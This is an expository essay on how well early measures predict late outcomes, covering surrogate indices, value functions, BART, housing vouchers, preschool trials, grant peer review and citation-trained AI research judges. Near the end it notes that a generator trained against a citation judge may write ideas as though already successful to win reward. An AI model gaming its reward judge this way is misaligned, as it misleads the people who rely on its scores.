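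Because the full data were available, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of early results, since people with the same early record later worked about equally often whether or not they had been in the programme. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside later had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. This may have barely biased the estimated effect, since a shortfall that is the same for participants and non-participants disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. In another county, the shortfall might differ between the two groups and bias the estimate.

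The estimate's accuracy also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Athey and colleagues calculated that without that assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect on employment from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

One successful case could be luck. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in development economics. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the trials followed people for between 5 and 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues hid the late outcomes, predicted the effect from earlier surveys, and compared the prediction with the measured effect.

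They tried several ways of building the index and measured everything in standard deviations of the outcome, so that they could compare income with school enrolment. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations. The table gives the results for versions that used only early measurements, without background characteristics. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines the average error with the spread around it.

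| How the index was built | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The one early measurement most correlated with the outcome | −0.059 | 0.110 |
| Linear regression on all early measurements | −0.049 | 0.105 |
| Lasso, which drops weak predictors | −0.051 | 0.104 |
| M-lasso, which also keeps measurements that the programme changed | −0.050 | 0.102 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | −0.057 | 0.115 |

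Estimates from the index averaged only about half of the true effect, and the typical error was about as large as the average effect. More elaborate statistical methods made little difference, which suggests that the early surveys lacked some of the necessary information.

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations for the underestimates. One is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. If deworming improves both a child's schooling and her social skills, but the survey covers only schooling, the index leaves out part of the benefit. The other is that the predictions varied far less between people than the true outcomes did, which they argue pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

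This second explanation is less convincing. Any sound forecast varies less than the outcome, because it can't include luck. In the invented job programme, the index predicts £80,000 for everyone with work, although some will earn far more and others far less. The estimated average effect is still correct if surrogacy and comparability hold. The reduced variation matters only if it comes from leaving out something the programme changed.

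In these trials, indexes that predicted the outcome better among untreated people were no better at estimating the programme's effect, which explains why the heart drugs misled doctors. Family wealth may predict a pupil's future income very well, but a new curriculum doesn't change that wealth, so wealth can't be used to measure the curriculum's effect. A useful early measurement must respond to the programme and affect the outcome.

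Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound because they are too low on average, but this is risky for any single programme. The average error is −0.05 and the spread is about 0.09, so if the errors followed a normal curve, nearly three estimates in ten would be too high. For the heart drugs, an estimate based on premature beats would have had the wrong sign.

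The test conditions also favoured the method. Bernard and colleagues built each index from the trial's own comparison group, so the relation between early measurements and late outcomes came from the same villages and years as the experiment. An evaluator who really lacked late outcomes would have to use records from elsewhere. The average error, ignoring direction, was larger for complicated programmes (0.107) than for simple ones such as cash transfers (0.059), but with only 16 programmes the difference could be due to chance.

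The index gives more precise estimates than the long trials. Its standard errors were on average 52 per cent as large, because it ignores changes in people's lives that have nothing to do with the programme. But standard errors measure only chance variation, and a city that reported "3, plus or minus 0.5" for its short contracts would be wrong despite the narrow range.

### Value functions

Reinforcement learning often relies on the same kind of estimate. A chess program that receives its reward only at checkmate can use a value function, which estimates from the present position how much reward is still to come. If a move raises the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, the training procedure can credit that move at once. The usual definition is:

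V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s]

Here, s is the present state, r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards, much as a discount rate does. Like the surrogate index, V is an expected late outcome given what we can observe now.

A program doesn't need to wait for the end of the game to improve this estimate. Suppose a news website's recommender estimates that a certain kind of reader will read 10 more articles this month. It shows her a story, she reads it, and it now estimates that she will read 12 more. With no discounting, that makes 1 + 12 = 13 articles, so the recommender raises its estimate for her earlier state part of the way from 10 towards 13. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. Through many small corrections, a late reward changes the estimates for earlier states, but each correction depends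 partly on other estimates, and only real rewards keep those accurate.

The assumptions are similar too. The state has to include everything about the past that affects later rewards, just as the early measurements have to capture everything the job programme did. The future also has to resemble the data the system learned from. That includes the system's own later choices, because the value of a chess position depends on how well the player will play it. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* warns of the same problem with later investments in the older records.

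Chess programs can correct their value functions because they finish millions of games. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, have to wait longer for outcomes. In 2019 researchers at Google presented SlateQ, which scores each video by the total engagement expected to follow from it, not only by the chance of an immediate click. They tested it in live experiments on YouTube. If the goal is for people to be glad of the time they spent, engagement is still only a proxy.

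Most experiments at technology companies last two weeks or less, but the companies want to know about much longer effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes their simplest solution, the "autosurrogate", which takes the early effect on a measure, sometimes multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the result as the late effect on the same measure. In Riverside, the effect after six quarters would have had to be multiplied by about 0.55 to match the late effect, and nobody could have known that at the time. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that a short experiment can also mislead a company about a change it intends to keep. For example, users might like extra notifications for two weeks but switch them off after two months.

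Some evidence suggests that training on a better estimate helps. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports on experiments at *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount. From the second month on, the surrogate index's estimates of the discounts' average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. The researchers also trained rules for choosing who got a discount. A rule trained on the index did detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice, but a rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not. This was a favourable setting, because later subscription payments closely resemble earlier ones and the newspaper could check the estimates after a year and a half.

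Errors in an estimate also matter more in training than in evaluation. The city applied its index to one job programme, whereas a recommender searches a huge number of items for those with the highest estimated value. It therefore tends to choose items whose value the estimate exaggerates, just as a city choosing the bridge with the lowest estimated cost tends to choose one whose cost the engineer has underestimated.

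### New kinds of programme

Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how predictions based on old records can fail for something new. If the records cover informative advertisements, and people who clicked on those often bought the product, an index based on clicks will predict good sales for a new clickbait advertisement. But clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, since clickbait is less likely to increase that too.

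A school district might use test scores at ten to predict how a new curriculum will affect earnings at forty. In older records, pupils with higher scores may have earned more because they understood more mathematics. If the new curriculum raises scores by drilling pupils on common test questions, the predicted gain in earnings may never appear. The district can guard against this by also measuring things the curriculum wasn't designed to improve, such as scores on a different test or how many pupils later choose advanced mathematics.

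The district can also partly test the method. After one year, it could use the index to predict the curriculum's effect on year-three results, then compare the prediction with those results when they arrive. A failure would show that early scores no longer predict later results as they used to. Success would be encouraging, but the curriculum could still affect adult life in ways that don't appear by year three.

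Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have correctly predicted late effects in past experiments. If six quarters of employment data predicted the late effects of many job programmes, an evaluator would have good reason to use the same measure for a similar programme. The library would be least useful for programmes unlike any that researchers have followed to the end. Research funders who treat citations as an early sign of a discovery's value have the same difficulty when the discovery opens a new field.

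Predicting a distant outcome requires old data, even when the programme is familiar. To predict earnings at forty from test scores at ten, the district needs records of people who were ten at least thirty years ago, and those people started work in a different economy. It could use more recent records if it predicted earnings at twenty-five instead, but it would then have to assume that a curriculum that raises earnings at twenty-five also raises them at forty.

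## Whether the verdict holds as the years pass

A district that adopts a curriculum after one good year assumes that later results will agree with the early ones. Stockholm's voters made the same assumption after seven months of the congestion charge. To check this assumption, researchers need projects that were judged at least twice, many years apart. Few exist, but in several well-known cases the later verdict contradicted the earlier one.

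A later evaluation may reverse an early verdict because the programme's effect takes years to appear. It may also do so because the later evaluators studied different people, lost touch with some of the original ones, or measured something else. Waiting was necessary only if the effect came late. Otherwise, a better early study might have reached the later verdict from the start.

### A railway judged for fifty years

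Melvin Webber, who had argued alongside Rittel that plans have no ultimate test, later graded one himself: the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, or BART, which connects San Francisco with the suburbs across the bay. Voters approved it in 1962, and the first trains ran in 1972. Its planners hoped it would ease road traffic, protect the old city centres and gather suburban growth around its stations. In *The BART Experience*, Webber likened it to "a huge social experiment", though one without a comparison group. But Webber (2002) recalls in *Introduction* that he and his colleagues at Berkeley had collected data before the trains started so that they could judge the results later.

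Webber's first verdict, in *BART's Outcomes* (1976), was harsh. He reported that the railway had cost $1.6 billion and carried 2 per cent of all trips in its three counties. It had half the expected riders, its fares covered about a third of its operating costs, and the roads were about as congested as they would have been without it. According to a summary in TR News' *BART*, operating costs were almost five times the forecast, and half the passengers crossing the bay had previously gone by bus. Offices were going up in downtown San Francisco, but Webber pointed out that Houston, Dallas and Denver were having similar booms without such a railway. He could see no effect of the railway on the suburbs.

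This was early to judge a railway meant to reshape a region, because trains had been crossing under the bay for less than two years. The official study published that April, the BART Impact Program's *Transportation and Travel Impacts of BART* (1976), also covered only an interim service. Two decades after the opening, Cervero and Landis (1997), in *Twenty years of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system*, updated the original research. Landis and Cervero (1999), in *Middle Age Sprawl*, give these figures for 1970 to 1990:

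| | Near BART | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 17.1% in the districts it served | 35.2% in the region's other districts |
| Job growth | 38.9% in the districts it served | 84.5% in districts without it |
| Change in number of homes | About −11% within a quarter of a mile of stations | +25% across the three counties |

A place that starts out nearly empty can grow by a high percentage while adding few jobs. In the two counties east of the bay, the districts with BART added 153,000 more jobs than the districts without it, although their growth rate was lower. The figures also don't show how the districts with BART would have grown without it. Their share of jobs may have been falling anyway as the outer suburbs grew, and BART may have slowed the decline.

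The railway did little without local policies to encourage building near stations. Offices are the clearest case of it having an effect in one place and not another. Nearly three-quarters of the office space built in San Francisco between 1975 and 1992 was within a quarter of a mile of a downtown station. East of the bay, the share was 15 per cent. Landis and Cervero attribute the difference largely to local policy, since San Francisco had cleared land by the waterfront and restricted offices elsewhere. The suburb of Pleasant Hill had a similar plan for housing, and builders put up more than 1,900 homes around its station between 1988 and 1993.

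In a 1999 editorial for the magazine *ACCESS*, Webber wrote that his team's pessimism in the 1970s was "probably premature", because land use changes slowly, but that the new research had confirmed it. Ridership on the original lines may still not have reached the 258,500 daily riders forecast for 1975. Judged by the criteria used in 1976, the early verdict held for more than twenty years.

Winston and Maheshri (2007) reached a more favourable verdict on BART using a different measure: whether each of 25 American urban rail systems was worth its yearly cost in 2000. They estimated that BART's trips were worth $542.5 million more to passengers than the fares they paid, and that the system saved road users $181.3 million in congestion costs. Subtracting BART's $624 million deficit leaves a net benefit of $99.8 million, or $36.3 million after allowing for the economic cost of raising taxes.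 With that allowance, BART was the only one of the 25 systems with a positive result.

Most of this is compatible with what Webber found, since a railway can miss its forecasts, fail to reshape the suburbs and still be worth running. The exception is congestion, which he thought BART had hardly changed. More passengers and busier roads may have made the railway more useful by 2000, but the method had changed too. Winston and Maheshri used a statistical model of how congestion costs vary with the length of a city's rail lines. If their congestion estimate is more than about 25 per cent too high, the stricter figure turns negative.

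The facts also changed. *The Bay Area just rescued its public transit system* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that fares covered 71 per cent of BART's operating budget in 2019 but only about 32 per cent in the latest financial year, which is close to Webber's figure of a third. The pandemic had emptied the trains, and many office workers now commute only a few days a week. *BART funding vote preserves lifeline for second chances* (CBS News) reports that voters approved a sales tax in November 2026 that should bring in about $310 million a year. An evaluator could have praised BART in 2019 for covering most of its operating budget with fares, but not in 2026, although the tracks were the same. Elizabeth Deakin, a planning professor at Berkeley, told Mother Jones that people should treat transit as a public service. By that standard, low fare revenue leaves a shortfall to fund but doesn't show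 that BART has failed.

### Moving to Opportunity

BART's evaluators could not compare the Bay Area with an identical region that had no BART. In the 1990s the American housing department avoided this problem by holding a lottery among families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. The experiment, Moving to Opportunity, had three groups. One received help finding a home and a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year could be used only in areas with less than 10 per cent poverty. Another received an ordinary voucher, and the third received nothing new.

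Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, reported on 4,248 households that entered the lottery between 1994 and 1997 and were interviewed in 2002. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between families offered the restricted voucher and families offered nothing. Positive numbers mean the families offered the voucher did better.

| Group | Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
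|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Work, earnings and independence from welfare | +0.017 | 0.031 |
| Adults | Mental health | +0.079 | 0.030 |
| Girls aged 15–20 | Health, behaviour and education combined | +0.136 | 0.034 |
| Boys aged 15–20 | Health, behaviour and education combined | −0.099 | 0.031 |

These are effects of the offer, and only 47 per cent of the families used it. If the offer did not affect the families who stayed, the effects of moving are about twice as large. The result for boys went against earlier research at single sites, which had given some reason to expect that boys would gain more than girls.

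A reader in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that moving did nothing for parents' earnings, helped daughters and harmed sons. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) later used tax records to follow the children in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*. Children whose families had used the restricted voucher before they turned 13 had incomes $3,477 a year higher in their mid-twenties, compared with a control group average of $11,270. They were also more likely to go to college. Both boys and girls in this younger group gained. Children who were older when they moved did not gain and may have been worse off.

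Lost participants are an unlikely explanation. Interviewers had reached 80 per cent of the adults by June 2002. They then chose three in ten of the rest at random, found 48 per cent of those, and gave their answers extra weight. Kling and colleagues count this as an effective response rate of 80 + 0.2 × 48, or about 90 per cent. The rate was about the same for girls and 86 per cent for boys.

The ages matter more, because the young people in the 2007 results had been between about seven and sixteen when their families entered the lottery, and the averages mixed children who would later gain with children who would not. Some of the change therefore came from examining a new subgroup. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will find an effect somewhere by chance. Kling and colleagues had 120 possible estimates, of which about six would pass the usual test of significance even if the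 vouchers did nothing. They guarded against this by averaging related measures and by deciding, before they saw the results, to separate boys from girls.

Chetty and colleagues had a reason to divide the children by age. In tax records covering millions of American families, Chetty and Hendren had found that children did better for each additional year they spent in a better area. A child who moves at eight has more such years left than one who moves at fifteen. This makes it less likely that dividing the children by age produced the result by chance. The outcome was also new, because nobody in 2002 could have measured what a teenager would earn at 25. An earlier study of the younger children might have found signs of the gain, but it could not have measured the gain directly.

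Another follow-up shows how misleading those signs could be. Between 2008 and 2010 Kessler and colleagues interviewed adolescents who had been eight or younger at the lottery. Boys in the restricted-voucher group had 2.2 times the odds of depression and 3.1 times the odds of conduct disorder, according to the summary in *Leveraging the Social Determinants of Health*. An official reading this in 2014 would have hesitated to move any family with a young son. Two years later the tax records showed a benefit from moving. Both findings may be right, because moving could make a boy unhappy at fifteen and still raise his earnings at twenty-five. The groups also overlap only partly, since the youngest children at the lottery were too young to have adult earnings when Chetty and colleagues did their study. They are now about thirty or older, so their earnings could be checked.

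### Preschool gains that fade and return

The Perry Preschool Project began in 1962 in Ypsilanti, Michigan, with 123 poor black children aged three and four who had low IQ scores. Researchers assigned 58 to a programme of daily classes and weekly home visits, which usually lasted two years, and 65 to a comparison group. The assignment was mostly random, but they moved a few children afterwards, partly because some working mothers couldn't take part. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart and colleagues, 2005) follows the children to age forty.

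| Age | Measure | Programme group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Average IQ | 95 | 84 |
| 10 | Average IQ | 85 | 85 |
| 40 | Arrested five or more times | 36% | 55% |
| 40 | Median yearly earnings | $20,800 | $15,300 |

An evaluator who stopped when the children were ten would have reported that the benefit had vanished. The later researchers interviewed 112 of the original 123 people, so too few were missing to have created the difference in arrests by chance. But the sample was always small, and that difference amounts to about eleven people.

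The verdict on Perry may have improved more because researchers measured other outcomes than because they waited longer. At fourteen, the programme group did clearly better than the comparison group on tests of school achievement, although their IQ scores were no higher. Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013) attribute much of the adult effect to lasting improvements in behaviour. If they are right, the children had kept a benefit all along that IQ tests didn't measure.

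Head Start, the federal preschool programme that began in 1965, reaches far more children than Perry did and spends less on each. In *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development*, David Deming (2009) compared children who attended Head Start with siblings who did not. The attendees' lead in test scores fell from 0.145 standard deviations at ages five and six to 0.055 at eleven to fourteen. Yet as young adults they were 0.23 standard deviations ahead on an index that included schooling, work, health and crime, which seemed to repeat the Perry pattern on a national scale.

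Deming's finding became less convincing with more data. *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start* (Pages, Lukes and colleagues, 2020) used ten more years of data from the same national survey and found no significant effect on the earnings of Deming's original group, with mixed evidence on their other adult outcomes. Among children born later, the estimated effects were mostly negative. Children who missed Head Start in later years may have had better alternatives, which would have lowered the programme's effect relative to those alternatives. Comparing siblings is also weaker evidence than a lottery, because parents had some reason for sending one child and not another, and that reason may have affected how the children turned out.

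In 2009 and 2010 some of Tennessee's state preschools had more applicants than places, and researchers from Vanderbilt University arranged for them to offer places in random order. At the end of the preschool year, children with an offer were ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations on tests of early skills. A year later the others had caught up. *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) then used state records to follow 2,990 children. Those offered a place broke more school rules and, from third to sixth grade, scored lower on state tests. The gap in scores was widest in sixth grade, at very roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

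Both the sample and the tests changed during the Tennessee study. The early results covered only about 1,100 children because researchers needed a parent's consent to test them, and in the first year parents in the comparison group consented less often. The state records covered nearly everyone. But the decline had already appeared in the smaller sample, on the researchers' own tests, by the end of second grade, so the change of sample can't explain all of it. A real late effect is the most likely cause. Nobody has established how it came about, but Dale Farran, one of the researchers, suspects that the classes spent too much time drilling letters and numbers, which would raise scores at five without helping children learn at ten.

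The verdict at sixth grade may not be final either. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) uses preschool lotteries held between 1997 and 2003. Attending preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores but raised the share of children who went straight to college by about 8 percentage points. This offers only limited hope of a similar recovery in Tennessee, where the older children are now about twenty-one, because preschool improved children's discipline in Boston but seems to have made it worse in Tennessee.

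### A counsellor for every second boy

The physician Richard Cabot planned the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in the 1930s to keep boys in two Massachusetts cities out of crime. His staff matched 650 boys in pairs with similar backgrounds and temperaments, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. Between 1939 and 1945 the counsellors visited the families about twice a month, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp. During the war they dropped some pairs to reduce their workload, which left 253 pairs.

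Powers and Witmer found in *An Experiment in the Prevention of Delinquency* (1951) that the programme had not reduced crime. The criminologist Joan McCord traced almost all the men in the 1970s and reached a worse verdict in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). Among men with a criminal record, 78 per cent of those who had been given a counsellor had committed more than one crime, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The treated men also showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and those who had died tended to have died younger. Yet two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them.

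McCord reached the same answer as Powers and Witmer to the original question, finding that the treated boys were about as likely as the others to acquire a criminal record. The harm appeared in outcomes that Powers and Witmer had not measured, or could not have measured while the men were young. Some of this harm may be due to chance, since McCord compared the groups on many outcomes. Little more than half the men returned the questionnaires, so lost participants are a much bigger problem for those results than for the court and death records.

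She and her colleagues later found the damage concentrated among boys whom the counsellors had sent to camp more than once. In the pairs that included one of these boys, the treated boy alone turned out badly about ten times as often as the untreated boy alone did. They attributed this to boys at camp encouraging each other's bad behaviour. But the counsellors chose who went back to camp and may have chosen boys who were already in trouble, a difference that matching the pairs in childhood doesn't fully remove.

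Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) revisited McCord's finding about early deaths in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*. They traced the men's deaths 72 years after the programme ended and found no detectable difference between the groups. McCord's finding had rested on little evidence, because only a few dozen men had died by the time she looked.

### Late tests that are not final

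Rittel and Webber denied that a wicked problem has either an immediate or an ultimate test, but the voucher lotteries show that it can have a late one. Chetty and colleagues compared adults whose families had won and lost the same draw when they were children, to estimate the voucher's effect on earnings in the mid-twenties. Their result does not establish its effect on depression at fifteen, and it may not predict earnings at fifty.

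A few questions do get settled. Now that most of the men from Cambridge and Somerville have died, further research is unlikely to change the comparison of their lifespans by much. But the effects of a programme can outlast the people who took part in it. Heckman and Karapakula (2019) found that the children of Perry participants had fewer school suspensions and were more often in work than the children of the comparison group. These children were not yet born in the 1960s, so nobody judging the programme then had included them.

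A housing department choosing which families should get its next vouchers can use the result for young children now, without waiting for every later outcome, while allowing that it may be wrong about some of them. How much it should allow depends on how often verdicts change. We can't estimate that from these cases, because they are famous partly for their surprising later results, and a programme that looks equally useful after one year and after twenty attracts less attention. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because funders have little reason to pay for a second look at a programme that failed at first, and so would miss any late success.

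Any count of reversals will include some that sampling error alone produced. Suppose that a programme has a constant effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and that an early and a late study each estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. Each study has about a 16 per cent chance of finding a negative effect. If their errors are independent, the two estimates will have opposite signs about 27 per cent of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). Following the same people in both studies would make the errors more alike and false reversals rarer. Researchers should therefore test whether the difference between the two estimates is larger than chance would produce, not just whether their signs differ.

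A fair count of reversals would start from a complete list, such as every randomised trial that one government department funded over five years, including the disappointing ones. Before seeing any results, the researchers would name the late outcomes and subgroups they would check, and when they would check them. With 100 such trials and a true reversal rate of 10 per cent, the estimated rate would usually fall between about 4 and 16 per cent. That range is wide, but a government could still use the estimate to decide whether to treat early verdicts as fairly safe or as little better than a guess.

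The main obstacle is that somebody has to start long before the answer is due. *How developmental neuroscience can help address the problem of child poverty* notes that researchers and funders are seldom willing to wait a decade or more. Public records make long follow-ups cheaper, provided that researchers ask participants at the start for permission to use them. But some records miss people who move. Kling and colleagues had earnings data only from the state where each person lived at the time of the lottery, so anyone who took a job in another state would appear to have no earnings. National tax records avoid most of that problem, but they can't show whether a boy was depressed at fifteen, so someone still has to ask him at the time.

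## Whether research can be judged before its value is known

Research funders face the same wait as the housing department, and they have to choose among projects that nobody has tried. They usually ask other scientists to read each proposal and score it. AI developers also want to score research ideas, but much faster, so that they can use the scores in training. Both groups need to know how much they can tell about the eventual value of research from a description of it.

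### What grant panels can predict

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has scored proposals for decades, so researchers can compare its scores with what the projects produced. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) made this comparison for more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations to the resulting papers. This held after accounting for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the review panels were not just rewarding famous names. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant with a score 10 points worse was also 14 per cent less likely to lead to a patent.

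A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. NIH scores are percentiles, so a score of 5 puts a proposal in the best 5 per cent. They looked only at the 102,740 funded grants with scores of 20 or better. Grants scored one point better received about 10 more citations on average, but grants with the same score differed so much that the score explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If scores and citations followed bell curves, the better-scored of two grants would receive more citations about 53 times in 100.

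Both findings can be true, because a funder with thousands of grants benefits from a small average advantage, while a panel choosing between two good proposals learns almost nothing from their scores. Success rates at NIH are often so low that panels have to make this kind of choice. *Research Funding*, an article that cites two smaller NIH studies with similar results, therefore argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers would reject the weak proposals and a random draw would choose among the rest.

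None of this shows that the panels were wrong about the proposals they rejected. A panel that correctly turned down eighty hopeless projects would look useless to anyone who studied only the twenty it funded. Testing its rejections would require funding some of the rejected projects. A lottery among the good proposals would at least show what the money achieves, because the scientists who won the draw could be compared fairly with those who lost.

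### Novel papers start slowly

Citations are a proxy for the value of research, and they take time to accumulate. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan showed in 2017 that this delay is a particular problem for unusual work. They studied research articles published in 2001 and called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1 per cent. But they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and their citation counts varied more.

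Two invented papers show how much the date of the count can matter:

| | Citations a year | Total after 3 years | Total after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine paper | 10 for three years, then 2 | 30 | 54 |
| Novel paper | 2 for five years, then 20 | 6 | 210 |

A funder that counts citations after three years will prefer the routine paper by five to one. If it then uses that count to choose its next grants, it will fund more routine work and may never see the later result. Even the count after fifteen years doesn't measure value directly, since scientists also cite papers to dispute them.

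### Forty-three ideas put to work

Part of the delay arises because research has to be done before anyone can cite it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to do the research quickly. In an earlier study, they had asked experts to rate ideas for new ways to prompt language models, for example to make them less biased or better at mathematics. Some ideas came from other experts and some from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated the system's ideas as more novel.

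For the new study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI one, without being told which. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a four-page paper about it. The 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

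| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure beforehand and lower on every measure afterwards. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, while that of the human ideas fell by only 0.05, a difference too large to put down to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas finished behind is weaker. The final gap in effectiveness is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same idea aren't independent, because reviewers who read about the same failed experiment will all mark it down. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final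 gaps was significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead but doesn't establish that they were worse.

The early scores also did little to predict which ideas would do well within each group. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas with higher early scores tended to get lower late ones. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas, and the true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could plausibly be from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement between reviewers would also weaken any correlation, even if the early scores were informative.

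The written reviews suggest why the scores fell. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" and made acceptance depend on the experiments. Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, took too many resources to run, or had not been compared with a strong alternative. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for a small project. Six of them called for people to assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions. The researchers also spent about 19 fewer hours on the average AI idea, which may have hurt the results, although reviewers rated the quality of the code equally in both groups.

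Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. The warning about early reviews depends less on which model was used, because early scores of human ideas also predicted little.

The late scores are better informed than the early ones, but they are still opinions. For effectiveness, reviewers used measured results to judge whether the new method beat the established ones. On their form, 3 meant "mostly ineffective" and 5 meant "mixed results", and the average score for each kind of idea fell between the two. For excitement, they had to guess whether the work would influence its field. A paper that got a 4 for excitement might still start a new line of research in ten years, which this study couldn't detect.

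### Learning from citations

Carrying out one idea took about a hundred hours, and reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of ideas. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how ideas will turn out and using its predictions as the reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, with citations as the outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback because the scores come from what other scientists chose to cite.

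They define the potential impact of a paper p as all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E means the expected value. The sum has no last term, just as Rittel and Webber's waves of consequences have no end. Tong and colleagues point out that two papers can be ranked even when both sums grow without bound, as long as the difference between them approaches a limit or keeps growing in one paper's favour. In practice, they had to use the citations received so far.

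The training has three steps:

1. Pair up papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, and label the one with more citations as the winner. The gap must be at least 8 citations and at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs from papers published up to the end of 2024.
2. Train a judge. It reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
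3. Train a generator. It reads a recent paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas, each written as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, and the reward for an idea is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

Matching by field and date matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite far more than others. The tournament compares ideas with each other instead of scoring each one alone. If an idea wins six of its seven comparisons, its reward is 0.86, and the training makes ideas like it more probable. But the average reward in each group of eight is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so eight poor ideas earn the same total as eight brilliant ones. The generator learns which of its own ideas the judge ranks higher, but the reward doesn't measure whether any of them is worth pursuing.

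### How far to trust the judge

Tong and colleagues tested their judges on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. The larger of their two main judges picked the more cited paper in 83.1 per cent of pairs, up from 71.7 per cent before training. A pair counted as correct only if the judge picked the more cited paper whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

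The underlying models' training data might have included information about some of these papers. But the judge scored 81.4 per cent on papers from the last four months of 2025, which appeared after its underlying model's release. Training also helped when both papers in a pair came from the same scientist, so the judge hadn't simply learned to recognise the topics of well-known laboratories.

This is good evidence that a model can predict which papers will attract attention early. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. At that age, the routine paper in the invented example is well ahead of the novel one in citations. Many training pairs used older papers with more years of citations, so the judge may have learned something about lasting influence, but the test on later papers covered too little time to show it.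 Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important papers sometimes receive few citations at first.

The test pairs were also easier than many real choices. The more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and led by at least 12 or 32 citations, depending on the field. A funder choosing between two strong proposals needs help with closer cases. The judge was less accurate in a field it hadn't trained on. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the smaller judge, which Tong and colleagues used to train the generator, was right 56.3 per cent of the time, only about 3 percentage points better than before training.

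A more basic difficulty is that the judge learned from abstracts of finished research. Those abstracts often report results, and a large improvement over earlier methods is a good reason to expect citations. But the generator writes abstracts for research that nobody has done. If it describes an idea as though it had already succeeded, the judge may treat the claimed success as evidence.

### Models grading models

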